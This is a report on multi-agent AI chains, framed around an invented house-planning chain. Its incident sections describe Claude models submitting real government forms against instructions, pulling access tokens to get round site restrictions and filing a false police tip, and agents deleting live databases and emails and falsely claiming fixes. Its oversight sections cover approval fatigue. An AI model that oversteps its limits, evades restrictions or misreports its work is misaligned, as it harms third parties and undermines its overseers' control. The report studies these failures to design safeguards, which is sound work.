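The strongest claims about eCheck's speed come from the company. In his part of the workshop, Archistar's founder presented permit times falling from 12 months to one or two, or to instant approval. StateScoop described the software as able to "instantly assess" designs, but the county told its first users to allow up to ten business days for results. The county's own workshop slides give no measured accuracy or time savings, and LA County slides from March 2026 list "time savings" as a benefit without a figure.

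CalMatters' *After devastating fires, L.A. made one part of rebuilding easy* (2026) quotes the state government's finding that local authorities issued permits for houses in the burnt areas three times faster than in the five years before the fires. But those authorities had also simplified the rules for replacement houses similar to the originals and let some designers certify their own plans, and the state had waived some building code requirements. One architect said planning approval now took three days instead of three months. With so many changes at once, it is hard to tell whether eCheck made any difference.

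Many plans still needed corrections. As of October 2025, the county had issued more than 470 permits in the Eaton fire area but returned more than 300 sets of plans with comments, according to Pasadena Now's *Altadena Rebuild Sees Surge in Permits, But Review Bottlenecks Persist* (2025).

### When a newer document replaces the old one

A building project's documents change while people are using them. A later document, called an addendum, may replace part of the original specification, for example by requiring thicker insulation. An agent that finds the original passage first may check or price the wrong insulation.

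Samsami (2026), in *From Chatbots to Coordinated Agents*, tested how often search software makes this mistake. She invented a bridge repair specification with 16 sections and six addenda that each changed one value or procedure. She then wrote 24 questions. Ten were about unchanged sections, six were about sections that an addendum had changed, and eight were distractors, worded so that a similar but wrong section looked relevant.

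The software compared the words in each question with the words in each passage, giving more weight to rare words, and returned the closest match. Samsami tried it with three versions of the index, the searchable collection of passages.

| Index | Unchanged sections | Changed sections | Distractors | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original specification only | 100% | 0% | 87.5% | 70.8% |
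| Addenda added | 100% | 50% | 87.5% | 83.3% |
| Addenda added and ranked first | 100% | 100% | 62.5% | 87.5% |

Without the addenda, the software returned an outdated passage for all six changed sections. Adding them fixed only half of these errors, because the wording didn't show that one passage replaced another. Samsami then added a rule that put an addendum first when it and the section it changes were the two best matches. This fixed the remaining errors but caused new ones, because the software sometimes ranked an irrelevant addendum first.

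The rule's value depends on the mix of questions. It raised accuracy by 50 points on changed sections and lowered it by 25 points on distractors. If these rates held on a real project, the rule would cause more errors than it prevented once there were more than twice as many distractors as questions about changed sections. This comparison counts all errors equally, which may be wrong if an outdated fire rating does more harm than a confused answer about paint.

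When Samsami split the text into short pieces of equal length instead of whole clauses, accuracy on changed sections rose from 50% to 67%, but accuracy on unchanged sections fell from 100% to 80%.

The test was tiny. It used made-up documents and a simple search method, and no language model read the results. A modern agent might search several times and notice that two passages conflict, but it can't find addenda that are missing from the index. For the house, the scheduler could keep a register of which document replaces which, so that ordinary software attaches the addendum whenever an agent opens the old section.

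### From a drawing to a loan request

A cost estimate starts with quantities, such as floor area and the number of windows. If the design is a building information model, an agent can use software to extract these directly. If it is a PDF, the agent has to find the scale, recognise the symbols and measure the lines. A wrong scale is especially harmful because it affects every length and area. If lengths come out 5% short, areas come out almost 10% short (0.95² ≈ 0.90).

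The agent then matches each quantity to a price. It has to find the right product, region and date, and the units have to agree, since one supplier may sell plasterboard by the sheet and another by the square foot. Finally, it adds a contingency, a reserve for costs that nobody can predict yet. With quantities *q*, unit prices *u* and contingency rate *c*, the total is

total = (*q*₁*u*₁ + *q*₂*u*₂ + … + *qₙuₙ*) × (1 + *c*)

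Small independent mistakes in item estimates partly cancel out in the total. If 25 items cost the same and each estimate is typically off by 10%, the total is typically off by 10% / √25 = 2%. A wrong scale or an old price list pushes many estimates in the same direction, so those errors add up.

There is much less evidence for budgets than for permits. ARCHER and the city pilots don't price anything, and Samsami's test ends once the software has found a passage. None of them compares an agent's estimate with a human estimator's figure or with the final cost. Both comparisons would be useful. An estimator can spot a missing item straight away, but may rely on the same outdated price list as the agent. The final cost, minus the cost of changes the owner made during construction, is a better test of the prices.

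The invented house shows how one wrong quantity can affect later steps in the chain. The final design measures 32 by 18 feet on the outside and has two storeys, so its footprint is 576 square feet and its floor area is 1,152. If a quantity agent measures between the inner faces of the six-inch walls, it gets 31 by 17 feet, a footprint of 527 square feet and a floor area of 1,054. Those measurements are correct for the rooms, but the prices in the cost formula are for outside dimensions.

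The cost agent applies the formula correctly and adds a contingency of 5%. A finance agent then prepares a loan request for 80% of the total.

| Item | Outside dimensions | Inside dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 1,152 sq ft | 1,054 sq ft |
| Construction cost | $246,860 | $229,220 |
| Contingency | $12,343 | $11,461 |
| Total | $259,203 | $240,681 |
| Loan request | $207,362 | $192,545 |

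With a contingency included, the correct total exceeds the owner's $250,000 limit, so the scheduler should have sent the design back or asked the owner. The chain continues because the wrong total is below the limit. As a result of the measuring error, the loan and the owner's share come to $240,681, which leaves no contingency and is $6,179 less than the house will cost even if nothing unexpected happens.

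The lender may not notice the error, because it affects both the cost and the floor area. If the lender divides the total by the floor area in the request, it gets $228 per square foot, which looks as normal as the correct figure of $225. The version check from earlier in the project would not catch the error either, since every agent used the latest drawing.

A deterministic check could catch the error by taking the outside dimensions from the building model, calculating 2 × 32 × 18 = 1,152 square feet, and comparing the result with the area in the estimate. It should run before the cost agent starts.

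## What deployed systems and incident reports show

Most of the evidence so far comes from tests that researchers designed. Companies also use agents for everyday work, and some developers have described how they run these systems. Their accounts mostly cover systems that worked well enough to keep. Incident reports cover cases where an agent deleted, sent or submitted something it should not have.

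### What companies keep in use

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 agent systems and surveyed 306 people who build agents for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Their main survey results come from 86 systems that were in regular use or in a pilot. Technology, finance and corporate services were the most common fields. Respondents could skip questions, so most figures cover fewer than 86 systems.

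| Survey result | Share | Systems with an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Runs at most 10 steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 |
| Runs fewer than 5 steps before a person steps in | 47% | 60 |
| People check the outputs | 74% | 31 |
| A language model judges the outputs | 52% | 31 |
| Mainly serves people, not other software | 92.5% | 67 |
| May take minutes or longer to respond | 66% | 53 |

By this standard, the invented house chain works on its own for an unusually long time. It completes twelve agent runs, each with several steps, before the owner sees anything.

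Of the 20 systems in the interviews, 16 follow a fixed workflow. One of them helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatments. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent decides how to do each task but can't change the order. Only one system lets its agent explore freely, and it does so in an isolated test environment, with automated checks on the results.

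Many teams also limit the damage an agent can do. One agent investigates faults in a company's software and writes reports for the engineers, but cannot change the software. About half of the surveyed systems serve their companies' own employees, who can often spot a mistake before it reaches a customer. For the house, a similar limit would be to have the chain prepare the application and a person file it.

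Checking the work is harder to automate than doing it. A programming agent can run tests on its code, but the insurance agent's developers may learn of a mistake only when an approval is late or the company loses money. Of the 20 teams, 15 had no benchmark for their system and relied on user feedback, expert opinion or comparisons between versions. Probably few of them could give a success rate like those from the controlled tests. Teams that used a language model as a judge sent its low-confidence judgments to experts, and some also had people check a random sample of the rest.

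In the interviews, teams reported more wrong results as tasks became more complex, especially when a system had to combine different kinds of data, as a chain that plans a house must do with drawings, legal text and price lists. Some teams kept an old model running because a newer one broke their workflow, so a developer who upgrades the design agent should test the whole chain again.

These figures are rough. The 74% is 23 of 31 systems, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Pan and colleagues found participants through their own contacts, online groups and events for agent builders, so the sample was not random. They advise against treating the numbers as fixed estimates for the whole industry. The newest models in the interviews were Claude Opus 4.1 and others of its generation, and companies may let current agents run for longer.

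It is also unclear how many of the systems were chains. Of the 22 respondents who answered, 59% used more than one model, but that could include a voice assistant that pairs a language model with speech software. The study also can't show that short, fixed workflows are more reliable, because it has no comparable group of long, open-ended ones. The builders believed the short ones were more reliable, and their systems had stayed in use long enough to be included in the study.

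### Keeping a chain running

Anthropic's research system fully qualifies as an agent chain. Early versions had vague task descriptions, duplicated searches and unnecessary worker agents, and its engineers dealt with these problems mainly by rewriting the agents' instructions. Under the rules they added, finding a simple fact needs one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison may need two to four workers making 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may need more than ten workers.

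If a tool failed half an hour into a run, restarting would waste the work already done, so Anthropic built the system to resume from the point where the error occurred. Ordinary code handles retries and saves progress at regular intervals. The system also notifies the agent when a tool is failing so it can look for another way, which worked surprisingly well. The lead agent saves its plan outside the context window because the system cuts off text beyond 200,000 tokens, which could include the plan.

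Updating the software is awkward too, because some runs are always in progress. Suppose the house chain is waiting for the owner's approval when its developer changes the format of the handoffs. The new permit agent might then look for a field that the old zoning agent never filled in. Anthropic avoids this by running the old and new versions side by side and moving users over gradually. Its engineers also found that small changes to the lead agent could unexpectedly change how the worker agents behaved.

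Some faults were visible only to people. Testers noticed that early agents chose websites written to rank highly in search results over better sources such as academic papers, so the engineers added guidance on source quality. A zoning agent with the same fault might take side-yard figures from a builder's blog instead of the town's code.

Anthropic sells the models in this system, so its performance figures deserve more caution than its list of faults, which it had little reason to invent. The system also has an easier job than a house chain in one respect, because it searches and writes reports that a user can throw away if they are bad, whereas a house chain's permit application goes to somebody else.

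### One person and hundreds of changes a day

*Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (Groth, 2026) describes a larger arrangement at Cindori, a Mac software company where Groth is the only person. He used to run several agents at once and carry information between them himself, for example by copying a bug report from the customer-support agent to a programming agent. At the end of August 2026, he began using schedulers to pass the information between agents.

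The chain now has three levels. Each product or area of work, such as marketing or customer support, has a scheduler that builds nothing itself but assigns each task, such as a bug fix or a new feature, to a worker agent with its own copy of the code. A fresh agent reviews the work before it goes into the product. A top-level scheduler passes new work to the right area, follows up on stalled work and sends Groth one summary each morning. The agents record their tasks and changes on GitHub, a site for storing and reviewing code, so the work doesn't depend on messages alone.

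Groth measures the effect in commits, which are saved changes to the code. His main product, Backdrop, had 363 commits from January to early September. With schedulers in OpenAI's Codex, it had 65 to 92 a week. At the end of September he moved the same setup to Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, and the count reached 1,516 in the second week of October. The company's projects together had 5,001 commits in two weeks.

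The jump in commits is too large to be chance, but it exaggerates the gain in useful work. Groth had often worked for a day or more before making a single commit, while agents may make many small commits to reach the same result. Commit counts also vary a lot for other reasons. Backdrop had 144 commits in one week in March, before Groth had any scheduler. The schedulers also can't explain all of the increase, because the largest rise came when he changed both the model and the software around it, and he credits the model.

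Groth now describes himself as the bottleneck. That is easy to believe, since another of his products, Sensei, received 662 sets of changes in five days. If he had spent eight hours a day just reading them, he would have had less than four minutes for each. He keeps the decisions on taste, direction and money, so work that needs one has to wait for him, as the house application waits for its owner.

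One builder's account can show that an arrangement is possible and how its parts fit together, but not how often it would work for other people, because those who tried it and gave up are less likely to write about it. Groth also knows his own software well and can correct most mistakes with another update, advantages that an owner who has never built a house lacks.

By contrast, *The Agent Team That Found More and Failed* (Bartak, 2026) describes a less successful trial at Orbyt Labs, a software company. A team of research agents produced more accepted findings than a single agent but resolved fewer of the briefs it received. The company did not keep the team. The trial was small, but it gives a reason not to judge a chain by how much it produces. A house chain could likewise return more drawings and notes than a single agent and still be less likely to deliver a complete application.

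### Real forms and a false police tip

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described what Claude had done on real websites during tests and in work inside the company. There were four kinds of unintended action:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee
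- using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies.

Two of the form cases resemble a permit filing. In one test, an unreleased model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that several times, when the copy failed to open or the model closed it by accident, the model went to the government's website and submitted the real form. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that it submitted forms several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

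As the second case shows, a permit agent told to "stop before filing" can accept the instruction and still file because it misjudges which button submits the form. Withholding the filing tool until the owner approves would prevent this, but only if the agent can't also reach the town's portal through a web browser.

In another case, Claude Mythos 5 was using a local government's property map, the kind of source a zoning agent would use, to work out where someone had taken a photograph. It could not click through the map's pages, so it found access tokens in the website's settings and used them to get the data directly from the server. Anthropic calls most of these actions "persistence", meaning that Claude got around a restriction when it should have stopped. Better handoffs would not necessarily help, since the restriction may already be clear to the agent.

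The false tip to the Philadelphia police had a different cause. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the tip form and wrote that it remembered someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms in general.

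Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and on 7 October told the police, who had not known about it. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the police then found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

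Anthropic judged that all these cases had minimal real-world impact, and it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police agreed that the harm was limited, but took the matter more seriously than Anthropic's description suggests. The tip did little damage because it went to spam. Nobody at Anthropic had arranged that, and the police have not explained why it happened.

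In the published descriptions, one Claude model takes the action in each case, so these cases are evidence only about single agents. They also come from tests and internal work, not customers' projects. A worker agent with a web browser could do the same things inside a chain, but these cases can't show whether a scheduler would make that more or less likely.

### Deleted data

The best-documented recent deletion also involved a single agent. PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings and payments. In April 2026 a programming agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's test environment when it found that its login details did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, reports that one request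 removed the live database and all the backups on the volume.

The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked. It had also found an access token that, unknown to PocketOS, allowed it to delete live data. Railway's system did not ask for confirmation. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane blamed these surrounding systems more than the model.

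TechYes' *Pocketos maker says an ai agent deleted our production database* (2026) notes that PocketOS started rebuilding its records by hand but eventually got the data back. The article advises caution about the details because some come from the agent's own explanation. A language model asked why it did something can give a plausible reason that played no part in the decision, so the record of its tool calls is better evidence than its explanation.

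*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), which recreates reported incidents, cites a news report that a single unsupervised agent deleted a television show's entire edit weeks before release. The backups had also failed, so the team had to edit the show again. The damage from such a deletion seems to depend more on the backups than on the agent, and a house project should keep copies of the building model where no agent can delete them.

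*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reviews nine incidents, including two more deletions by single agents. In July 2025, a programming agent on the Replit platform deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. In the other, an agent called OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta, who attributed this to the agent losing her instruction to wait for approval when it summarised its conversation. If she is right, the failure that Wang and colleagues produced in their email test has also happened in real use.

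The paper proposes that the software record the user's approval and each destructive tool call, so that anyone can later match one against the other. This works when a tool has a separate command for deleting an email, but less well when the agent can run any command on a computer, because a record of the user's approval does not prove that they knew which files the command would delete.

Agents often fail to notice the damage they cause. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 reports of agents harming or exposing files, some of which were demonstrations rather than accidents. Among the reports that included the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and made false statements in 11%, such as claiming to have fixed bugs that were still there. Among the reports that showed whether the files were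 recoverable, 40% involved some permanent loss.

Overwriting files was slightly more common than deleting them (44% of reports compared with 39%), and it can be harder to notice. If a structural agent deletes the beam calculations, the permit agent will probably find the file missing, but if it overwrites the file with a placeholder of the same name, the application may look complete.

### Why incidents don't add up to a failure rate

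It is tempting to count these cases and conclude that agents are dangerous, or that a handful of accidents among millions of runs makes them safe. Neither follows, because the number of reports depends on several things besides the failure rate:

reports = runs × failure rate × share noticed and reported

Suppose one chain handles 10,000 jobs and fails badly on 2% of them, and its users report 5% of those failures. Another handles a million jobs and fails badly on 0.1%, but its users report only 1% of the failures. Outsiders usually know only the number of reports, which is ten for both chains, even though the first fails 20 times as often per job.

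People may notice only a small share of failures. The Philadelphia police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them, and an expert whom Mint cites suspects that leading AI companies have had other incidents that they have not detected or disclosed. Public records could not settle whether he is right. News coverage also favours dramatic failures, such as a database disappearing in nine seconds, over errors such as a house estimate that is $18,000 too low, which looks like an ordinary overrun.

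This probably hides failures in chains more than failures in single agents. In the PocketOS case, one tool call did the damage, and the victim could identify it within a day. If the town refuses a permit because a condition disappeared between two handoffs, the owner may blame the rules, the designer or the town, and never look at the traces. So the lack of well-documented chain incidents here is weak evidence that chains are safe.

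Even a company with complete records has to decide which runs to count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. A setup error gave the models internet access, although their instructions said they had none. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents. It missed the fourth because it left out some transcripts that also turned out to involve internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

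Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000. Four in 481 million is one in about 120 million, a rate over 2,500 times lower. The second rate is lower because that search included a great many runs in which such an incident was unlikely or impossible, not because the models had become safer. The owner of the house couldn't use either rate to estimate their own risk, because their agents would do different work with different safeguards.

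Incident databases have problems of their own. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss", although PocketOS later recovered its data. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) separates harm that happened from harm that someone showed to be possible. Its example of possible harm is a 2025 demonstration with Microsoft 365 Copilot, one of several signs that text in outside documents can misdirect an agent. No customer is known to have lost data that way, so counting the demonstration alongside the Replit deletion would mix possible harm with actual harm.

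Incident reports are much better at showing how a failure happened and which safeguard was missing. A developer can use the PocketOS case to test whether any agent in the house chain could delete the building model and its backups. One incident is enough to justify that test, even if such deletions are rare.

To measure its failure rate, a company would have to pick completed runs at random and check them thoroughly, whether or not anyone had complained. If 300 of these runs contained no serious failure, the rate would probably be below 1%, because a chain that failed 1% of the time would complete 300 runs without a failure only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without a serious failure. A firm that designs 100 houses a year would need 30 years to collect that many, and would have replaced its models many times by then.

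## How well people can supervise a chain

A company can learn how often its chain fails by checking finished runs at random, but these checks come too late for an owner whose faulty application has already reached the town. People can also approve the plan before work starts, approve each action that matters, or stop a run that is going wrong.

| Form of supervision | What the person sees | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
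|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the plan | The list of tasks and assumptions | A misread request or a missing step | Mistakes in carrying out a good plan |
| Approving an action | One request, such as submitting a form | A wrong recipient, amount or moment | Faults in the work behind the request |
| Sampling finished work | The result, and perhaps the trace | Wrong figures and recurring faults | Rare errors |
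| Stopping a run | Progress messages and alarms | Endless loops and work that has drifted from the request | Anything quick or silent |

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that when an agent's mistakes can be serious or irreversible, people have to supervise it while it works, not just review its outputs. This supervision only helps if people notice the mistakes.

### Approving a plan

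A plan is the easiest thing to review because it is short, and people can review it before any harm occurs. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people do this with 248 online participants and an agent that ran on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. The participants supervised six everyday tasks in a simulation, including a currency exchange, a credit card payment and a trip to Japan. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

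Three of the six plans had faults. Depending on the task and the group, 79% to 97% of the participants who could not edit the faulty plans trusted them. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so one transaction never happened. Letting people edit this plan raised the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%.

Editing also damaged good plans. The plan for setting a weekday alarm was correct, but the agent's success rate fell from 95% when nobody intervened to 75% after people edited the plan. Reviewing actions helped most with the trip to Japan, where the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Success on that task rose from 6% to 23%. Across all six tasks, the agent succeeded 54% of the time without supervision and 56% when people could change both the plan and the actions, a difference that could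 easily be chance.

Programmers seem to trust an agent's plans less than its single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. Some of the rejected plans were probably sound, since a user may prefer another approach.

### Approving actions one at a time

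An approval rate of 97% could mean that almost all the actions were fine, or that people had stopped reading. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers who thought they were in an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in the session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

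The testers had none of their own data at risk, so people protecting their own files might do better. The stakes were the same throughout a session, so they don't explain the decline during it. Fatigue is a likely cause, but the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how supervision changes with experience. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people who have used it for 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. The most common reason for interrupting is to correct Claude or give it missing technical information.

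Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the data do not show how many mistakes either group missed. Someone who approves nothing beforehand also has more reason to interrupt later.

An agent can also stop and ask for clarification. On complex tasks, Claude Code did this more often than its users interrupted it. The owner of the lot can answer a question such as "one storey or two?" in a few seconds without having to watch the agent work, but the agent will only ask if it detects that it lacks the information.

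### Finding faults in finished work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of people checking an agent that uses the web, each with 12 participants from a large technology company. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

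The researchers then tried three ways of summarising a finished run.

| Display | Wrong answers people recognised |
|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% |
| Short text with links to evidence | 52% |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% |

Each display came with different questions, which may explain some of the gap. People's explanations suggest that they often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart may also have done worst, then, because it shows the process without the details where the agent went wrong.

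In the last study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full trace and linked each item to its evidence. People judged 77% of answers correctly, compared with 73% using the ordinary display, a difference too small to mean much with 12 participants. They found errors faster, but they were more confident when they missed one, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. A row of green check marks may have reassured them even when the agent had ticked an item wrongly.

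Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, followed reviewers step by step to see where they failed. They gave 36 people who knew some Python a series of short programming tasks and a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a planted fault that the supplied tests did not reveal. The participants knew the tests covered only basic functions.

| How far people got | Tasks, out of 71 |
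|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the fault | 35 |
| Understood the evidence | 30 |
| Fixed the fault | 26 |

Two more people fixed the fault in other ways, bringing the total to 28 of 71, or 39%. Nearly everyone checked something, but many reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check itself. One program ignored refunds that it should have subtracted from a customer's bill. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this error, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not.

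Here too, people's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found the fault. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults and beginners 17%, but frequent users of agents did no better than people who rarely used them.

Feedback may help, since the share of faults participants fixed rose from 28% to 51% after they saw their results from the first half. They also fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved only six people, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

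All these studies used short tasks with known answers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises oversight research for relying on artificial checking exercises like these. An owner would probably check work on their own house more carefully than an aquarium price. But they would also have far more material to check, and most owners know less about beams than the participants knew about Python.

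### The arithmetic of attention

Suppose a chain sends 40 approval requests a day and each takes three minutes to read properly, for a total of two hours. Ten such chains would take 20 hours a day, so the firm would need at least two and a half people working eight-hour days on nothing else. One person handling all the requests in eight hours would have 72 seconds for each.

The firm can reduce the load of supervision by asking, for each kind of action, how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. The chain can repeat a search or return to an earlier version of a drawing, but a filing or a payment leaves the firm's control as soon as the agent sends it.

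| Kind of action | Requests per chain per day | Supervision | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches and drafts | 30 | None beforehand | 0 |
| Costly but reversible, such as a redesign | 8 | Software checks all; a person samples two at 3 minutes each | 6 |
| Costly and hard to undo, such as a filing | 2 | A person approves each, at 10 minutes | 20 |

Supervising each chain now takes 26 minutes a day, so ten chains take 4 hours 20 minutes, even though the most serious decisions get more than three times as long as before. The mix of decisions in this example is invented. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls from its customers' systems, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but almost half the sample was software work, where people can usually restore an earlier version.

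An agent can misclassify an action, as in the false tip to the Philadelphia police, where an agent treated a real form as a harmless exercise. It is therefore safer for the firm to classify the tools beforehand, and to put any unfamiliar tool in the group handled most cautiously, than to let the agent classify each action as it goes.

How much work people must review also depends on how well a system identifies the results that need review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Over 1,000 results, that difference would mean 96 more reviews.

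### Reducing supervision in stages

A firm might supervise a new chain closely and relax as good results accumulate. Utah is trying this with medical prescriptions. In October 2026, a company called Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI prescribes creams and gels for adults with mild to moderate acne. The supervision has three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a doctor reviews every prescription before it goes out.
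2. For the next 400, the AI sends the prescription and a doctor reviews it afterwards.
3. After the 500th patient, doctors check only a sample.

Reports differ on the last stage. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes a weekly sample, while HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes a monthly sample of at least 10% of prescriptions.

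If a share *r* of prescriptions contains a serious error, the chance of at least one appearing among *n* patients with one prescription each is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

| Serious errors | Chance of one in the first 100 | Chance of one in the first 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 in 100 | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

The first two stages are thus good at finding common problems. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*, Nolla says its system agreed with doctors in more than 96% of internal test cases. If it does equally well with patients, doctors should disagree with up to about four of the first 100 prescriptions, enough to see which kinds of cases cause disagreement. But an error that affects one patient in 1,000 will probably not appear before the 500th.

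Sampling finds rare errors slowly. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month, on average one of them contains a serious error, and doctors check a random 10%. They would find one error every ten months on average, with a 30% chance of finding none in a year (0.999¹²⁰⁰). Checking the same share weekly instead of monthly would find errors sooner, but not more of them. These figures hold only if doctors recognise every error in the prescriptions they check, which studies of reviewers make doubtful.

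The pilot includes other safety checks. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes weekly check-ins with patients, and Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that Nolla must tell the state about any harmful reaction within 24 hours. Patients can also see the likely side effects themselves, which are redness, dryness and peeling. This makes a schedule that misses rare errors easier to defend here than for riskier drugs. The head of the American Medical Association still doubts that AI can meet the standards for practising medicine alone.

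Staged supervision is a worse fit for houses. At 100 houses a year, a firm would need five years to get past its 500th, and the owner would get no early warning of an undersized beam. Staged supervision would suit the firm's cost estimates better, since the firm makes several for each house and can compare them with builders' quotes.

### Stopping and undoing a chain

A user can stop a single agent by interrupting its loop. A chain has several loops, and its agents keep working while the user decides what to do. If someone takes five minutes to notice a problem, ten agents that each act every 30 seconds will have completed 100 actions, compared with ten for a single agent.

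Suppose the lot's owner has approved the filing, and an hour later a neighbour mentions that the ground is soft. By then, the permit agent has submitted the application and paid one of the town's two fees. The design agent is halfway through moving a wall in the builder's drawings, and the cost agent has asked a supplier to hold some timber. Closing the program would leave a pending application, a partial payment, a half-changed drawing and a supplier who expects an order.

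A proper stop therefore takes several steps:

1. **Cut off access.** The filing, payment and email tools refuse new requests, so the stop works even on an agent that never receives the message.
2. **Switch off automatic recovery.** A self-healing scheduler might otherwise treat the stopped agents as faulty and restart them.
3. **Settle the tasks in progress.** The design agent discards its private copy of the drawing, and somebody checks whether the town's portal is still processing a request.
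4. **Deal with outside effects.** The owner withdraws the application, asks for a refund and cancels the timber.

The last step needs a list of everything the chain has sent outside. The software should write each entry before it sends the request and mark it complete afterwards. If it wrote the entry only afterwards, a stop between the request and the entry could leave a payment unrecorded.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that restoring a system can leave consequences outside it in place, and suggests measuring those remaining effects and their cost. For example, going back to an earlier drawing does not remove the newer one from the town's files. The town may keep the fee, and the supplier may have turned away another customer. Some actions cannot be reversed at all, which is a good reason to put a checkpoint before them.

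### Microsoft's draft rules on shutdown

Stopping a chain also depends on its agents not working around the stop. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that the draft bars models from resisting correction or shutdown, expanding their own goals, or hiding their reasoning from reviewers. If a model can finish a task only by breaking a rule, it must fail the task.

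In the house chain, a permit agent without a soil report would have to return "not finished" instead of filing. The draft also ranks the policies of the business running the model above the user's preferences. If the design firm forbids filing without a soil report, the owner could not persuade the agent to file without one.

Microsoft's code of conduct describes how the company wants its models to behave, but training may not fully achieve that. The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* reports that the company planned to use the code in training after six weeks of public comment. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document meant to guide development from 2027, so there is no evidence yet of its effect. Even if a model always accepts shutdown, stopping it does not undo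 actions it has already taken, such as sending an application.

### The case for automated checks

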